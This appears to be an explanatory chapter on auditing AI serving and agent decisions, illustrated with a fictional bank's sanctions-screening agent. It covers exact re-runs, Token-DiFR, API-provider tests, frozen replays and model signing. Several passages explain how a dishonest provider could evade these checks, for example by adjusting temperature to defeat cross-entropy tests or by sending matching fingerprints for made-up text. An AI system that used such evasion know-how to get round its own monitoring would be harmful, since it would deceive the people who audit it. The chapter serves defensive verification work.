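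A version for an organisation that hosts its own model could go as follows:

1. Record the configuration pin, including every item that can affect the arithmetic.
2. Before relying on the check, run some old prompts alone and in batches of several sizes, with and without cached text. If the outputs differ, exact comparison will not work for this set-up.
3. For every live response, keep the full input, the seed, the output and, if storage allows, the logits.
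4. At each check, draw a random sample of responses and run them again on a separate machine with the same pin.
5. Compare the results bit by bit.
6. Investigate every mismatch. Start by repeating the re-run. If the two re-runs differ from each other, the test machine is at fault. If they agree with each other but not with the record, compare the two machines' pins item by item, then swap one component at a time until the match returns.

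In step 4, the team should generate each answer again, token by token. Feeding the old answer in as a prompt is faster, but it can make an exact comparison fail even when nothing is wrong, as it did for Qin and colleagues, who got 3 matches out of 384.

The logits are worth keeping because the final text can match by chance. Karvonen and colleagues tested quantized models, which store their numbers with fewer bits to save memory and computing. Even 4-bit versions chose the same token as the original at 92% to 93% of positions. If the bank's agent answered only "hold" or "release", a quantized copy would probably give the same word most of the time, but its logits would differ.

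Interpreting a mismatch in an exact check requires no statistics, because ordinary noise cannot explain it. If 299 randomly chosen responses all match, the zero-failure bound puts the share of altered responses below 1%. However, the live service must also run in deterministic mode, because a re-run with different kernels would round differently. To check a few hundred payments this way, a bank would have to process all 20,000 more slowly.

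### Allowing for some variation

Many organisations will not accept that trade-off, or they use several kinds of GPU whose outputs never match bit for bit. They can still use Token-DiFR (token divergence from reference), a method from Karvonen and colleagues, to check whether a response differs from the reference implementation's output by no more than ordinary rounding would cause.

It relies on the fact that random choices become repeatable once both sides know the seed. Many serving programs choose tokens by the Gumbel-Max method. For each possible token i, the software takes the logit ℓ and adds random noise g, multiplied by the temperature T:

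z(i) = ℓ(i) + T × g(i)

To choose a token, the sampler adds random noise to each token's logit and picks the token with the highest total. The noise comes from the Gumbel distribution, so each token is chosen with exactly the probability the model assigns it. If the provider and verifier use the same seed, they get the same noise and can pick different tokens only if their logits differ.

To check a response, the verifier feeds the prompt and the provider's whole answer into the reference implementation at once. This is often three to five times faster than generating the answer, and one early disagreement does not derail the rest, because the reference always continues from the provider's text. At each position the verifier works out which token it would have picked and computes

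score = z(verifier's token) − z(provider's token)

If the two tokens are the same, the score is zero. Suppose, with invented numbers and a temperature of 1, that the verifier's logits are 2.00 for "hold" and 1.90 for "release", and the seed gives noise of 0.30 and 0.45. The verifier's totals are 2.30 and 2.35, so it would pick "release". The provider's GPU rounded slightly differently and got logits of 2.04 and 1.88, so the provider's totals were 2.34 and 2.33 and it picked "hold". The score is the difference between the verifier's totals for the two tokens, 2.35 − 2.30 = 0.05, which is small enough for rounding to explain. If the provider had returned a token with a verifier total of 0.35, the score would be 2.00, which rounding very rarely produces.

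One token is weak evidence, so the verifier caps extreme scores to keep a single outlier from dominating, then averages the scores over a large batch. To find out how high the average can be when nothing is wrong, the team runs the declared configuration on hardware it trusts and scores many batches. It might then set the threshold at the level that only 1 in 100 of these batches exceeds. A team that ran one such check a day would still get three or four false alarms a year.

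Whoever calibrates the check must also decide which differences to accept. When Karvonen and colleagues ran Qwen3-30B with a different software library, it differed from the reference about as much as a version with a quantized cache (the model's working memory of the text so far). They excluded that library from their main baseline as too different, although it was running the right model at full precision. Another team could reasonably have included it, which would have made their check less sensitive.

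### How well it works

Karvonen and colleagues report that provider and verifier agree on over 98% of tokens. Agreement was about 99% for two smaller models in every set-up with an honest provider, while for Qwen3-30B it ranged from 95% to nearly 100% depending on the chips and software.

They measure detection by AUC, the area under a curve that plots the share of faulty batches caught against the share of honest ones wrongly flagged as the threshold changes. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen faulty batch has a higher score than a randomly chosen honest one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect separation. The table shows their results for Qwen3-30B when the honest baseline included two types of GPU, the A100 and the newer H200.

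| Fault | 100 tokens | 300 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong random seed | 0.9999 | 1.0000 | 1.0000 | 1.0000 |
| 4-bit quantization of the model | 0.978 | 0.9993 | 1.0000 | 1.0000 |
| 8-bit quantization of the cache | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.98 | 1.0000 |
| Temperature 1.1 instead of 1.0 | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.77 |

The 4-bit result at 300 tokens is impressive but slightly overstates how well the check would work in practice, because an AUC also counts thresholds with too many false alarms to be usable. When the researchers considered only thresholds that flag fewer than 1% of honest batches, the figure was 0.977 at 300 tokens and reached 1.000 only at 1,000 tokens. A cautious team would therefore use at least 1,000. Karvonen and colleagues give a typical price of a few dollars per million tokens, so checking even a batch of 10,000 would cost only a few cents.

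With few false alarms allowed, the check detected the small temperature change no better than chance, even with 10,000 tokens. This is probably because raising the temperature to 1.1 left 99% of tokens unchanged, while moving the correct model from one GPU type to the other left only 97% unchanged. When provider and verifier used the same type of GPU, software and division of work between chips, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect even this fault. The simplest remedy is therefore to run the check on the same hardware as the live service.

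Cross-entropy, which measures how improbable the provider's tokens are under the reference model, did detect the temperature change. But a provider that secretly runs a 4-bit model can easily evade this check by adjusting the temperature until the average cross-entropy looks normal. In the paper's test, this reduced detection by cross-entropy almost to chance, while Token-DiFR still detected the 4-bit model. Both measures come from the same run of the reference model, so there is little reason not to compute both.

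Karvonen and colleagues also propose Activation-DiFR, which compares the model's internal values instead of its tokens. The provider compresses these values into a short fingerprint and sends it with the answer, and the verifier computes its own to compare. The fingerprints can differ even where the tokens agree. The method detected 4-bit quantization with an AUC above 0.999 from two tokens, and it needs no shared seed. However, it checks only the model's calculations, not the choice of tokens, so a provider could write any text, run it through the correct model and send a matching fingerprint.

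### Two serving faults from 2025

Karvonen and colleagues cite a bug that Anthropic disclosed in 2025. It systematically prevented the company's service from choosing the most likely tokens. The bug went undetected for weeks, during which users who wrote in English sometimes got Thai or Chinese characters in reply, and some of the model's code contained obvious syntax errors.

The fault was in the step that picks tokens, so the model itself could have been sound, and fingerprints of its internal values would probably have matched throughout. Token-DiFR should have exposed the fault quickly, because wherever the reference model gave one token a much higher probability than the others, the provider's token would have scored badly. The researchers simulated a related bug rather than replaying the actual one. In their simulation, the software ignored the logits for 1% of tokens and picked at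 random from the top few candidates. For Llama 3.1 8B, modest batches were enough to detect it. For Qwen3-30B with mixed GPUs, averaging the scores did not detect the subtlest version, so the researchers had to give extra weight to the rare large scores.

The other case concerns different companies serving the same model. Moonshot AI, which developed the open-weight model Kimi K2, compared outside providers of the model with a reference implementation. Karvonen and colleagues report that some providers were only 61% to 72% similar to the reference on coarse statistics of how the model called tools. If a bank's agent chose the cheapest provider, the agent could have used its sanctions-list tool quite differently than it did in testing.

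The Kimi K2 comparison did not need shared seeds or logits, so it is a good first check for an agent. The bank could run a few hundred past payments each month and count how often the agent consults the sanctions list, opens a customer profile or makes a malformed request to a tool. A large shift in these counts would justify a closer look, but small changes would be hard to tell from chance.

### When the customer sees only an API

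The fictional bank rents its model through an API, a connection for sending requests and receiving answers. If the model is open-weight, the bank can download a copy and use Token-DiFR at temperature zero, where there is no random noise to synchronise.

In November 2025, Karvonen and colleagues ran this check on five companies that served Llama 3.1 8B, using about 500,000 tokens from each. Groq's answers were close to the full-precision reference, and SiliconFlow's resembled those of the 8-bit version it advertised. Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra differed more, though Cerebras and DeepInfra were using an older conversation format and system prompt, which probably explains much of their difference. A high divergence score therefore shows that a provider's setup differs from the reference, not necessarily that it is worse. A dishonest provider could also pass the check by serving the proper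 model only at temperature zero, a setting few ordinary customers use.

Statistical tests use the overall pattern of answers, so they work at ordinary temperatures without a shared seed. Karvonen and colleagues describe two such tests. Gao, Liang and Guestrin collect answers to the same prompts from the service and from a trusted copy, then measure how similar they are. If answers from the same source resemble each other more than they resemble answers from the other source, the service is probably running a different model from the copy. Zhu and colleagues take one answer per prompt from the service and typically 100 from the trusted copy, then rank the service's answer among the copy's answers using the copy's probabilities. If the two models are the same, every rank is equally likely, so a cluster of high or low ranks points to a difference. This test did not reliably detect 8-bit quantization.

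A customer using a closed model has no trusted copy to test it against. The customer can still compare this month's answers with a set saved at approval, or track the probabilities of single tokens, as Chauvin and colleagues did. Either method can reveal that something has changed since approval, but not whether the provider was running the right model at that point.

Establishing that requires the provider's cooperation. *IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) proposes random audits based on verifiable computation, a family of techniques that let one party prove it ran a program correctly without revealing the program's secrets. The provider first publishes a fingerprint of its full-precision model, which commits it to that model while keeping the weights private. During normal service, it stores a small amount of data for each token. An auditor sends requests while posing as an ordinary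 customer, then reveals itself and requires the provider to prove how far the logits used for those answers were from the full-precision model's logits.

Testing a single request can miss a fault. With thresholds that the researchers estimate would wrongly flag fewer than 1 in 100,000 honest requests, the test caught 42% to 99% of requests where a smaller model had replaced the claimed one, but only 1.3% to 10.3% of those where the provider had used 8-bit numbers. Auditing many requests makes it more likely that a cheating provider is caught. If a provider cheats on a tenth of requests and the test catches 1% of those, each audited request has a 1 in 1,000 chance of exposing it, so about 3,000 audits give a 95% chance of at least one detection. The false-alarm estimate is less certain, because the researchers saw no false alarms in the few thousand requests they tested and had to extrapolate.

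The scheme reduced the provider's output by at most 1%. Proving an audited answer took 400 to 900 times as long as producing it, but almost no requests need a proof. The prototype ran the proof inside a secure enclave, a protected area of a processor that can attest to which program it ran, instead of relying on cryptography alone. The auditor therefore has to trust the hardware. The guarantee also assumes that a cheating provider is trying to save money, cheats on at least 10% of requests and cannot recognise the auditor.

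A provider could instead run every request inside an enclave on the GPU itself. Guo and colleagues say this slows an H100 by about 20% and works only on certain NVIDIA chips. Zero-knowledge proofs are mathematical evidence that anyone can check, so they don't require trust in any hardware, but they are far too slow for routine use. Karvonen and colleagues cite a system that needs 2,646 seconds per token for a 7-billion-parameter model, which is small by current standards. At that speed, proving a 100-token explanation of one held payment would take about three days.

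With a closed model, the bank's best option is probably to ask for a contract under which the provider runs a check like Token-DiFR on its own traffic and reports the results. This requires no new research. In the meantime, the bank can keep comparing the agent's answers and tool calls with those it saved at approval.

### What a match leaves open

A perfect match shows only that the provider ran the declared computation. Qin and colleagues say that a system can meet their definition of determinism and still produce outputs that differ from what the model should give. A model with a fault from its training will also repeat that fault when it is re-run. If the bank's agent mistook a common surname for a name on the sanctions list, it would hold the same innocent customers' payments every time, and each re-run would match the record.

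The reference implementation can be wrong too. If it has the same sampling bug as the live service, for example because both use the same version of the serving software, their outputs will agree and the check will miss the bug. Building the reference from separate software where possible helps, but it brings back some of the rounding differences that make small faults hard to detect. The team also needs to know that the reference has the right weights, which is the purpose of signed model files.

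Deterministic mode can also hide how close a decision was. In the Feynman experiment, ordinary variation between runs showed that the model had two nearly equal ways to continue. With batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 runs continued the same way, which hid the near tie. If the bank's agent is almost evenly split between holding and releasing a payment, identical re-runs will make the choice look firm. The bank could keep the logits and check them for near ties, or re-run some payments with harmless changes, such as reordered fields, and have an analyst review any whose outcome differs.

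## Re-running an agent's decision, tool calls included

Even if the model repeats its computation exactly, an agent can reach a different decision on a re-run if its tools return different results. Suppose a bank's agent released a payment on Tuesday after finding no match on the sanctions list, and the authorities added the recipient to the list on Thursday. A re-run on Friday would hold the payment, and each decision would be correct given the list on that day.

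The agent may also take different actions when it is re-run. Each tool response becomes part of the model's next input, so a small difference in one step can change every later one. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, Mehta (2026) tested agents built on four models, running each one ten times on each of 200 questions that required combining facts from several documents. The agents followed an average of 2.3 to 4.2 different sequences of actions per ten runs, depending on the model.

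### Live tools and recorded tools

In a live re-run, the agent gets the old input and calls the tools as they are today. In a frozen replay, it gets the tool responses from the time of the original decision. Khatchadourian (2026), in *Replayable Financial Agents*, points out that these test different things. A bank can use a live re-run to see what the system would decide about the case now, and a frozen replay to check whether the agent still reaches the same decision from the same evidence.

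The bank learns most by running both the frozen replay and the live re-run. If the frozen replay repeats the old decision and the live re-run does not, the data or the tools have probably changed. If the frozen replay differs too, the cause is the model, the prompt, the surrounding software or chance. Repeating the frozen replay several times helps to show whether the difference is due to chance.

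Neither kind of run may carry out real actions, since a re-run that released a payment would pay the recipient twice. The team has to replace the payment tool with a stand-in that records what the agent tried to do. It also has to reset any simulated accounts between runs, or the second run will start with a payment already on hold from the first.

A team can also freeze the model's responses. Chawla and Koul (2026), in *Chronicle*, record an agent's model calls, tool calls and routing decisions, then choose which steps to rerun and which to fill in from the record. In one of their six test incidents, a request worth about $1,000 became a sale of 1,000 shares, worth about $190,000. To test a repaired trading tool that caps the value of a trade, they gave it the model's recorded request and ran only the steps from that point. In all six incidents, their tests failed on the faulty code and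 passed on the repaired code. When they filled in every step from the record, the tests failed on both versions because the repaired code never ran. The trial shows that the mechanism works but gives no general detection rate, since Chawla and Koul simulated the model and wrote the incidents, repairs and tests together.

### Calls that the recording does not contain

A frozen replay runs into trouble when the agent asks a question that it did not ask the first time. If the agent looked up only the sender last week and now looks up the recipient too, the recording has no answer to give. Khatchadourian therefore wants an explicit rule for such calls. The bank could use this one:

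1. If the tool and its arguments match a recorded call, return the recorded response.
2. If they do not, answer from a dated copy of the sanctions list and customer profiles, saved on the day of the decision.
3. If no such copy covers the question, stop the run and label it "unmatched".

If the agent makes a tool call during the re-run that isn't in the original record, sending it to today's tools would mix live results with recorded ones. Returning an error message is no better, because the agent may respond by holding the payment.

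Chronicle uses a simpler rule. It answers the first call to a tool with that tool's first recorded response, the second with the second, and so on, and it stops if the number of calls differs from the record. It misses changes in the order of calls if the counts stay the same. If the original run looked up the sender and then the recipient, and the new run reversed them, each lookup could receive the other's profile. Chawla and Koul note that checking the order of calls would catch these changes with little overhead, but they have not released such a check. Matching on arguments, as in the bank's rule, avoids this mix-up.

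The bank should report unmatched runs and count them in the total. In these runs the agent strayed furthest from its earlier path, so dropping them would make the agent look more consistent than it is.

### What counts as the same

Two runs can match in some respects and differ in others. The levels below follow Khatchadourian, with invented examples from the bank.

| Level | What the team compares | A difference it can reveal |
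|---|---|---|
| Decision | Release, hold or refer | One run holds a payment that another releases |
| Set of tools | Which tools the agent used | One run never opens the customer's profile |
| Order of tools | Names, order and repetitions | One run checks the sanctions list only after trying to release the payment |
| Arguments | What the agent asked each tool | One run searches for "Petrov" and another for "Petrova" |
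| Returned values | What each tool answered | The same search finds a match in one run and none in another |

If two runs match in their calls and arguments, they also match in the order and set of tools. They can still reach different decisions, so the decision needs a separate comparison.

Before comparing records, the team has to decide which differences to ignore. The order of fields in a request usually doesn't matter, but a changed account number nearly always does. Khatchadourian warns against discarding fields just to improve the score. He also wants records to show whether the agent used no tools or the logger failed to save the calls, since both leave an empty list.

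### Case unanimity

A simple score for repeated runs is case unanimity, the share of cases in which every run matched. For a case q that the team runs k times,

u(q) = 1 if all k runs match at the chosen level, and 0 otherwise

U = the average of u(q) over all cases

A unanimity of 84% therefore means that all runs agreed in 84% of the cases, not that 84% of the runs agreed with a reference run.

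The score depends heavily on k. Suppose an agent releases a certain payment with probability 0.9 and holds it with probability 0.1, independently each time. The chance that all k runs agree is

0.9^k + 0.1^k

For the same agent, this is 73% with three runs and 43% with eight, so two unanimity scores are comparable only if they come from the same number of runs. Three matching runs are also weak evidence that an agent is consistent, since one with this 90/10 split would produce them nearly three times in four. To have a 95% chance of seeing both decisions, the bank would need to run that one payment 29 times.

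Other scores give partial credit. The modal share is the fraction of runs that gave the most common result, so it is 67% when two of three runs match, while the unanimity score is zero. Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one run's list of tools into another's, divides this count by the length of the longer list, and subtracts the result from 1. If one run makes four calls and another makes the same calls but skips one, their similarity is 0.75.

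### What the DFAH studies found

Khatchadourian, who works at IBM, applied these comparisons to two synthetic financial tasks with 50 cases each. In the first, an agent investigated a suspicious transaction and chose whether to dismiss it, investigate further or escalate it. In the second, the agent chose whether to fix, escalate or quarantine a financial record containing an error, such as a negative trade price. He calls his framework the Determinism-Faithfulness Assurance Harness, or DFAH. The 2026 version of the study covers 2,957 executions in 12 configurations, each combining a model, its software set-up and one task. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so the figures are mainly useful for showing how the choice of measurement changes the result.

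| Model and task | Runs per case | Decision unanimity | Tool-set unanimity | Tool-order unanimity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B, transactions | 8 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-OSS 20B, transactions | 8 | 86% | 100% | 92% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, transactions | 3 | 82% | 100% | 44% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, data errors | 3 | 84% | 56% | 26% |

In the last row, the agent repeated its decision in 84% of cases but the order of its tool calls in only 26%. In the negative-price case, for example, all three runs quarantined the record, but only one called the tool that alerts a human. A team that compared only the decisions would have missed this difference. In three cases, GPT-OSS called its tools in the same order but changed its decision.

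Khatchadourian admits several defects in the records. When his software could not find a valid decision in the model's answer, it filled in a default ("investigate" for transactions, "quarantine" for data errors) without marking it as one. It also rewrote the logs of cases whose decisions changed and left their tool outputs empty. The Anthropic models ran at the provider's default temperature, although the logs recorded a temperature of zero.

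The unmarked default makes the 84% figure especially doubtful. Khatchadourian's later *DFAH-Bench* (2026) reports that "quarantine" was the most common decision in 49 of the 50 data-error cases for Claude Sonnet 4, so some of the agreement may come from the software that read the answers. Even if none does, an agent that quarantines almost everything will make consistent decisions whether or not it examines the cases closely.

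In July 2026, Khatchadourian ran the same 100 cases three times each on two newer models, GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, and this time saved the arguments and returned values. He measured modal share, the share of a case's runs that gave its most common result. For decisions, it was 95% on Terra and 94% on Sonnet 5. It fell to 69% and 67% for the order of tools, and to 52% and 45% for full paths, which include arguments and returned values. These results cover only cases with three complete records, which accounted for 95% of runs.

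With three runs, the modal share cannot fall below 33%, so 45% is close to the minimum. A 45% share means that all three of Claude Sonnet 5's paths differed in at least 65% of cases. Much of this variation may be harmless, because an exact comparison counts a reworded explanation as a different argument. But in one case, the model used the same four tools in the same order and reached the same decision from different evidence. Because of a small change in its search text, one search found no history while the other found a record of 50 similar cases.

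### Which differences matter

Yagubyan offers some evidence that changes in which tools an agent calls matter more than changes in the arguments it passes to them. He ran six models ten times on each of 19 office tasks, such as finding an email and scheduling a meeting, with simulated tools that always returned the same result for the same call. Where the tool sequences were very similar across runs, 90% of runs were correct, compared with 61% where they were less similar. Variation in arguments was not significantly related to correctness.

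The first result follows partly from the scoring, because Yagubyan counted a run as correct only if it had used all the required tools. The second result averages over arguments that differ greatly in importance, such as the capitalisation of a name and the address on an email. A changed account number matters to a bank even if it rarely happens, so the team should choose the important arguments by hand.

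Yagubyan also found that 60% of divergences began in the first two steps. Comparing only the opening calls would give an early warning with little computation, but it would not catch an agent that skips a sanctions check just before releasing a payment.

Averages can hide the cases that need attention. In one of Khatchadourian's older configurations, decisions and paths had the same agreement rate, 99.625%, because a case whose path changed offset a case whose decision changed. In *PHREEQC-MCQ-200* (2026), a benchmark for agents that use scientific simulators, an agent's overall accuracy can vary by a standard deviation of only 5.5 percentage points across re-runs while its answers to 59% of the questions switch between right and wrong.

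### Records that someone can replay

A frozen replay needs the original prompt, tool responses, settings and software versions, and somebody has to find them months later. In *Reliable Before Profitable*, Mao, Ye and colleagues (2026) tested how much the organisation of these files matters. Their system, QuantHarness, uses AI agents to turn written requests into trading strategies. The researchers asked another AI model, acting as auditor, to find the evidence needed to replay each of 44 records of the system's work. All 44 replays succeeded when the files were organised by stage, linked and indexed. None succeeded when the same files were in an unorganised list or when the auditor had only the final outputs.

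The contrast is probably overstated. The auditor had 12 tool calls per record and needed about 20 items. It could request several items in one call only in the organised version, so the test measured the effect of a better search tool as well as better filing. A replay also failed if any required item was missing, so the final-outputs version could not have succeeded because it never included the intermediate files.

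The 44 successes were also not full re-runs of the agents. Mao and colleagues repeated the automated validation and the test on past market data, then reconstructed whether the system should have accepted the strategy. They took the AI reviewer's recommendation from the record instead of running the reviewer again. Even so, it is sound advice for a team to try replaying a few old cases soon after it sets up logging, while it can still add whatever is missing.

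### A weekly replay at the bank

The following schedule and results are invented. Each Monday, the bank takes 100 cases: 40 ordinary releases, 20 releases above €10,000, 20 payments that the agent held or referred, and 20 permanent cases from the approval tests, whose correct handling is known.

1. The team runs each case five times against frozen tool responses, with a stand-in for the payment tool.
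2. It runs each case once more against today's tools.
3. It adds five test payments to people who joined the sanctions list that week. The agent should hold all five.
4. Software compares the decisions, the tools used and the important arguments, which are names, account numbers and amounts. It ignores the wording of explanations.
5. An analyst reviews the cases in which something important differed.

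This comes to 605 runs, about 3% of one day's traffic. The five test payments check for a fault that comparison alone would miss. If the sanctions list stopped updating in March, live re-runs would keep matching the old decisions, and the matches would be falsely reassuring. Khatchadourian argues more generally that a team should say beforehand which decisions should stay the same and which may change.

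| Difference between runs | Response |
|---|---|
| One run releases the payment and another holds it | An analyst decides the case and checks what happened to the real payment |
| Same decision, but one run skipped the sanctions check | Treat as a failure and look for other payments released without a check |
| A lookup used the wrong person or account | Investigate the same day |
| Two independent lookups changed places | Record it and take no action |
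| The live re-run differs and all frozen runs match the old decision | Look for the change in the data and decide whether it justifies the new decision |

Suppose all runs of a case reached the same decision in 92 of 100 such cases at approval, but in only 81 this week. Chance alone would produce a fall that large about one time in a hundred, so the team should look for a change in the model or prompt. An analyst can review the 19 cases with differing decisions in about an hour and a quarter.

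Running every live payment three times and referring all disagreements to people looks impractical for the bank, given the results for the newer models in *DFAH-Bench*. A modal share of 95% over three runs means that between 7.5% and 15% of cases contained at least one disagreement. At 2,000 payments an hour, that would be 150 to 300 referrals, and the analysts can handle only 30. The bank could still run a small group of risky payments this way.

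### Whether repeatability is worth buying

Repeatability helps investigators because an engineer who can reproduce a wrongly released payment can change one component and see whether the error goes away. But the bank can get much of this benefit from good records and a frozen replay, without paying for slower, deterministic serving of all its traffic.

Equal treatment is another reason to want determinism. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that inconsistent approvals and denials erode users' trust, and that varying sequences of actions make compliance audits harder. However, a deterministic system is guaranteed to give the same answer only for the same input, and no two customers send identical payments. To treat customers alike, the agent must also ignore differences that should not matter, such as the format of a date. Rabanser and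 colleagues measure this separately, as robustness.

None of this shows that an agent's decisions are correct. For a task with success rate p, the consistency score of Rabanser and colleagues is (2p − 1)², so an agent that always fails gets a perfect 1, as does one that always succeeds. Khatchadourian found an example of this problem when he compared two AI gates, models that decide whether an agent's proposed action may go ahead. He ran each gate three times on 108 constructed banking situations with known correct verdicts.

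| | Gate that writes out its decision | Gate that picks from fixed options |
|---|---|---|
| Modal share of verdicts | 93.1% | 98.7% |
| Correct verdicts | 82.6% | 54.5% |
| Situations with the same wrong verdict all three times | 9 | 46 |

A buyer who tested only repeatability would have chosen the worse gate. In a separate test on other cases, reformatting the input also changed the verdicts of the gate with fixed options more often than those of the other gate, by about 8 percentage points. However, missing answers ruled out the planned statistical test.

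Agreement between runs is still some evidence of accuracy. In Mehta's experiment, agents were right on 82% to 87% of the questions where they followed at most two different paths, and on 41% to 65% of those where they followed four or more. Part of the gap arose because hard questions cause both errors and variation. Answering only when three runs agreed raised accuracy to 87% or 88% for three of the four models, but left about four questions in ten unanswered. It barely improved accuracy for the fourth model, Gemini 3 Pro.

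Taking a majority vote across runs raised accuracy by at most two percentage points, because the agent repeated many of its errors. On 5.5% to 10% of questions, depending on the model, the agent stuck to one or two paths and its most common answer was wrong. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, these questions accounted for 61% of errors. This suggests that as an agent becomes more consistent, comparing its runs may reveal a smaller share of its mistakes.

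Some designs make part of the system repeatable without changing the model. In *Insuring Every Action* (Chen, 2026), the model proposes an action and ordinary deterministic software decides whether to execute it. Given the same proposal, rules and state of the world, that software always makes the same decision, so an auditor can replay it exactly even if the model would now propose something else. For routine periodic tasks, *Good to Go* (2026) turns one recorded agent run into a fixed procedure that needs no further model calls. A fixed procedure would suit a daily report better than payment screening, where the agent is needed for unusual cases.

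The bank would probably gain more from the 20 permanent cases with known answers than from a higher unanimity score, because those cases can expose a mistake that the agent makes in every run.

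## Provenance audits: establishing what is running and where it came from

When a re-run gives a different result, the team has to find out which component changed, and for that it needs a reliable record of the components used in the earlier run. A provenance audit checks that record against the live system. Much of this is ordinary record-keeping, but the auditors also need cryptography to show that nobody altered a file on its way from its maker to the running system.

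### What to record

The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026), made up of the G7 countries' national cybersecurity agencies, has published voluntary guidance on what an AI "bill of materials" should contain. A bill of materials is an inventory of a system's parts in a format software can read. The guidance has 50 entries, including ones for models, datasets, infrastructure and security measures. None is specifically for the system prompt, which is a serious gap for agents, so the table below adds one. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file. The bank's entries are invented.

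| Component | What to record | At the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Producer, version, parent model, hash of each file | Provider's version name; hash unknown |
| Training and fine-tuning data | Sources, methods of collection and labelling, processing steps, hash of each dataset | Unknown |
| System prompt | Full text, author, approver, date, hash | Prompt 14, complete record |
| Retrieval sources | Supplier, update schedule, loading script, date and hash of each copy | Sanctions index, which a script rebuilds every night from a data vendor's file |
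| Tools | Owner, version, hash, permissions, the description that the model reads | Payment tool 3.2 and four others |
| Safety filters | Version, thresholds, who can change them | Provider's filters; version unknown |
| Serving software | Versions of libraries and drivers, type of hardware | Unknown |

Tool descriptions are easy to overlook. In their guidance on AI agents, the Australian government's cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC) and agencies in four other countries warn that agents choose tools with persuasive descriptions more often. Someone could therefore change which tool an agent uses by editing a description, without touching the tool's code. The agencies also advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, which would rule out the fictional bank's agent.

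CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), which the US cybersecurity agency wrote with 17 partner organisations, covers software in general. CISA asks for a new inventory with every version of a product, and asks authors to distinguish information they do not have from information they are withholding. The bank would list the model's hash as unknown in its own inventory, but the provider would list it as withheld, and the bank could at least ask for it. CISA lets authors leave out files that are not code, so an inventory could follow its guidance and still omit the prompt.

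Inventories often have large gaps. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, ran an automatic inventory generator on 97,940 models from Hugging Face, a public library of AI models. All the inventories had the required fields, but these contain little more than what is needed to identify a model. Fields about the model's limitations, responsible use and environmental impact were often weak or missing. The study covered only models with more than 100 downloads, about 3% of the library, and the rest may well have worse documentation. It also checked only whether fields had content, not whether that content was true.

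### Hashes, signatures and build statements

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length, and the same file always gives the same string. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces a string of 64 characters. The hash of the word "hello" begins 2cf24dba, and the hash of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 hash, so if two hashes match, the files are almost certainly identical.

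To check a file by its hash, the bank needs to know the correct hash. An attacker who can replace a file on a download site can often replace the hash listed beside it too. A digital signature solves this problem with a pair of keys. The signer keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key, which anyone can use to check that a file was signed with the private key.

A toy version of RSA, one of the older signature schemes, shows how this works. The signer publishes the numbers 33 and 3 and keeps the number 7 secret. Suppose the hash of a file is 4. The signer raises it to the secret power, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder, which is the signature:

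4^7 mod 33 = 16

Anyone can check the signature with the public numbers:

16^3 mod 33 = 4

The result equals the file's hash, so the signature is valid. If someone alters the file and its hash becomes 5, the check still gives 4, and the mismatch exposes the change. To sign the altered file, the attacker would need the secret number, 7. That is easy to work out in this example because 33 is 3 × 11, but real RSA keys use numbers of more than 600 digits that nobody can factor in a reasonable time.

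A valid signature shows only that somebody with the private key signed the file, so the bank also has to check whose key it is. ASD's ACSC warns of attackers who publish malicious tools under names similar to those of legitimate ones. Such a tool can carry a valid signature from the attacker's own key. A safe check therefore accepts only the expected signer's signature.

A signed build statement records how a file was made, which a signature on the file does not show, even when it comes from the right person. The statement lists the hash of the finished file, the inputs, the process and the platform that ran it, and the platform signs the whole record. For the bank's payment tool, it might record that a certain build server produced a file with a given hash from revision 812 of the source code. An auditor can then compare that hash with the hash of the running tool and check that revision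 812 is the one the bank's engineers reviewed.

The *Build* track of SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), an industry specification now at version 1.2, grades how far others can rely on provenance statements. Level 1 requires a statement, which may be unsigned and is easy to forge. At level 2, a hosted build platform generates and signs the statement, which protects against tampering after the build. At level 3, the platform also isolates builds from each other and prevents the build steps from accessing the signing key, which protects against tampering during the build.

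In the Codecov attack, someone used leaked credentials to upload a malicious file to the place where users downloaded the software. A build statement would have shown that the file did not come from the expected build. In the SolarWinds attack, the intruder compromised the build platform and inserted malicious behaviour into every build. A signature added at the end of such a build would cover the malicious code too, so only the stronger protections of level 3 would have made this attack much harder.

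| Evidence | Link it secures | A fault it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Hash | From the approved copy to the running copy | Staff approved the wrong file |
| Signature | From the signer to the customer | Someone altered the file before the signer signed it |
| Signed build statement | From the source files to the finished file | The source files were harmful |

### How developers sign models

A model consists of several files, including the weights, the settings and the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens. If the developer signed each file separately, an old tokenizer could be paired with new weights and every signature would still be valid. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), therefore recommends signing a single manifest that lists every file and its hash. The user checks the signer and the signature, then recomputes each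 file's hash and compares it with the manifest.

CoSAI advises users to check the files right after downloading them and, ideally, again just before loading them into memory, because someone could alter them in between. The check should also flag files that the manifest doesn't list, because an attacker could otherwise add one without causing a mismatch.

*An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a common format for these signatures that works with any type of model file and several kinds of key. NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. When Maruseac and colleagues wrote, they planned to add standard fields for training data and hardware, but the format did not yet have them, so a basic signature shows who published a model but not what went into it.

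CoSAI calls this basic protection the first of three levels of maturity. At the second, signatures link a model to the models and data it came from. At the third, the developer also signs detailed statements about training and test results, and the customer's software can automatically reject a model that breaks the customer's policy. Google (2023) made a similar case for extending SLSA to machine learning, on the grounds that people cannot answer every question about a model from its signature.

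### An audit at the bank

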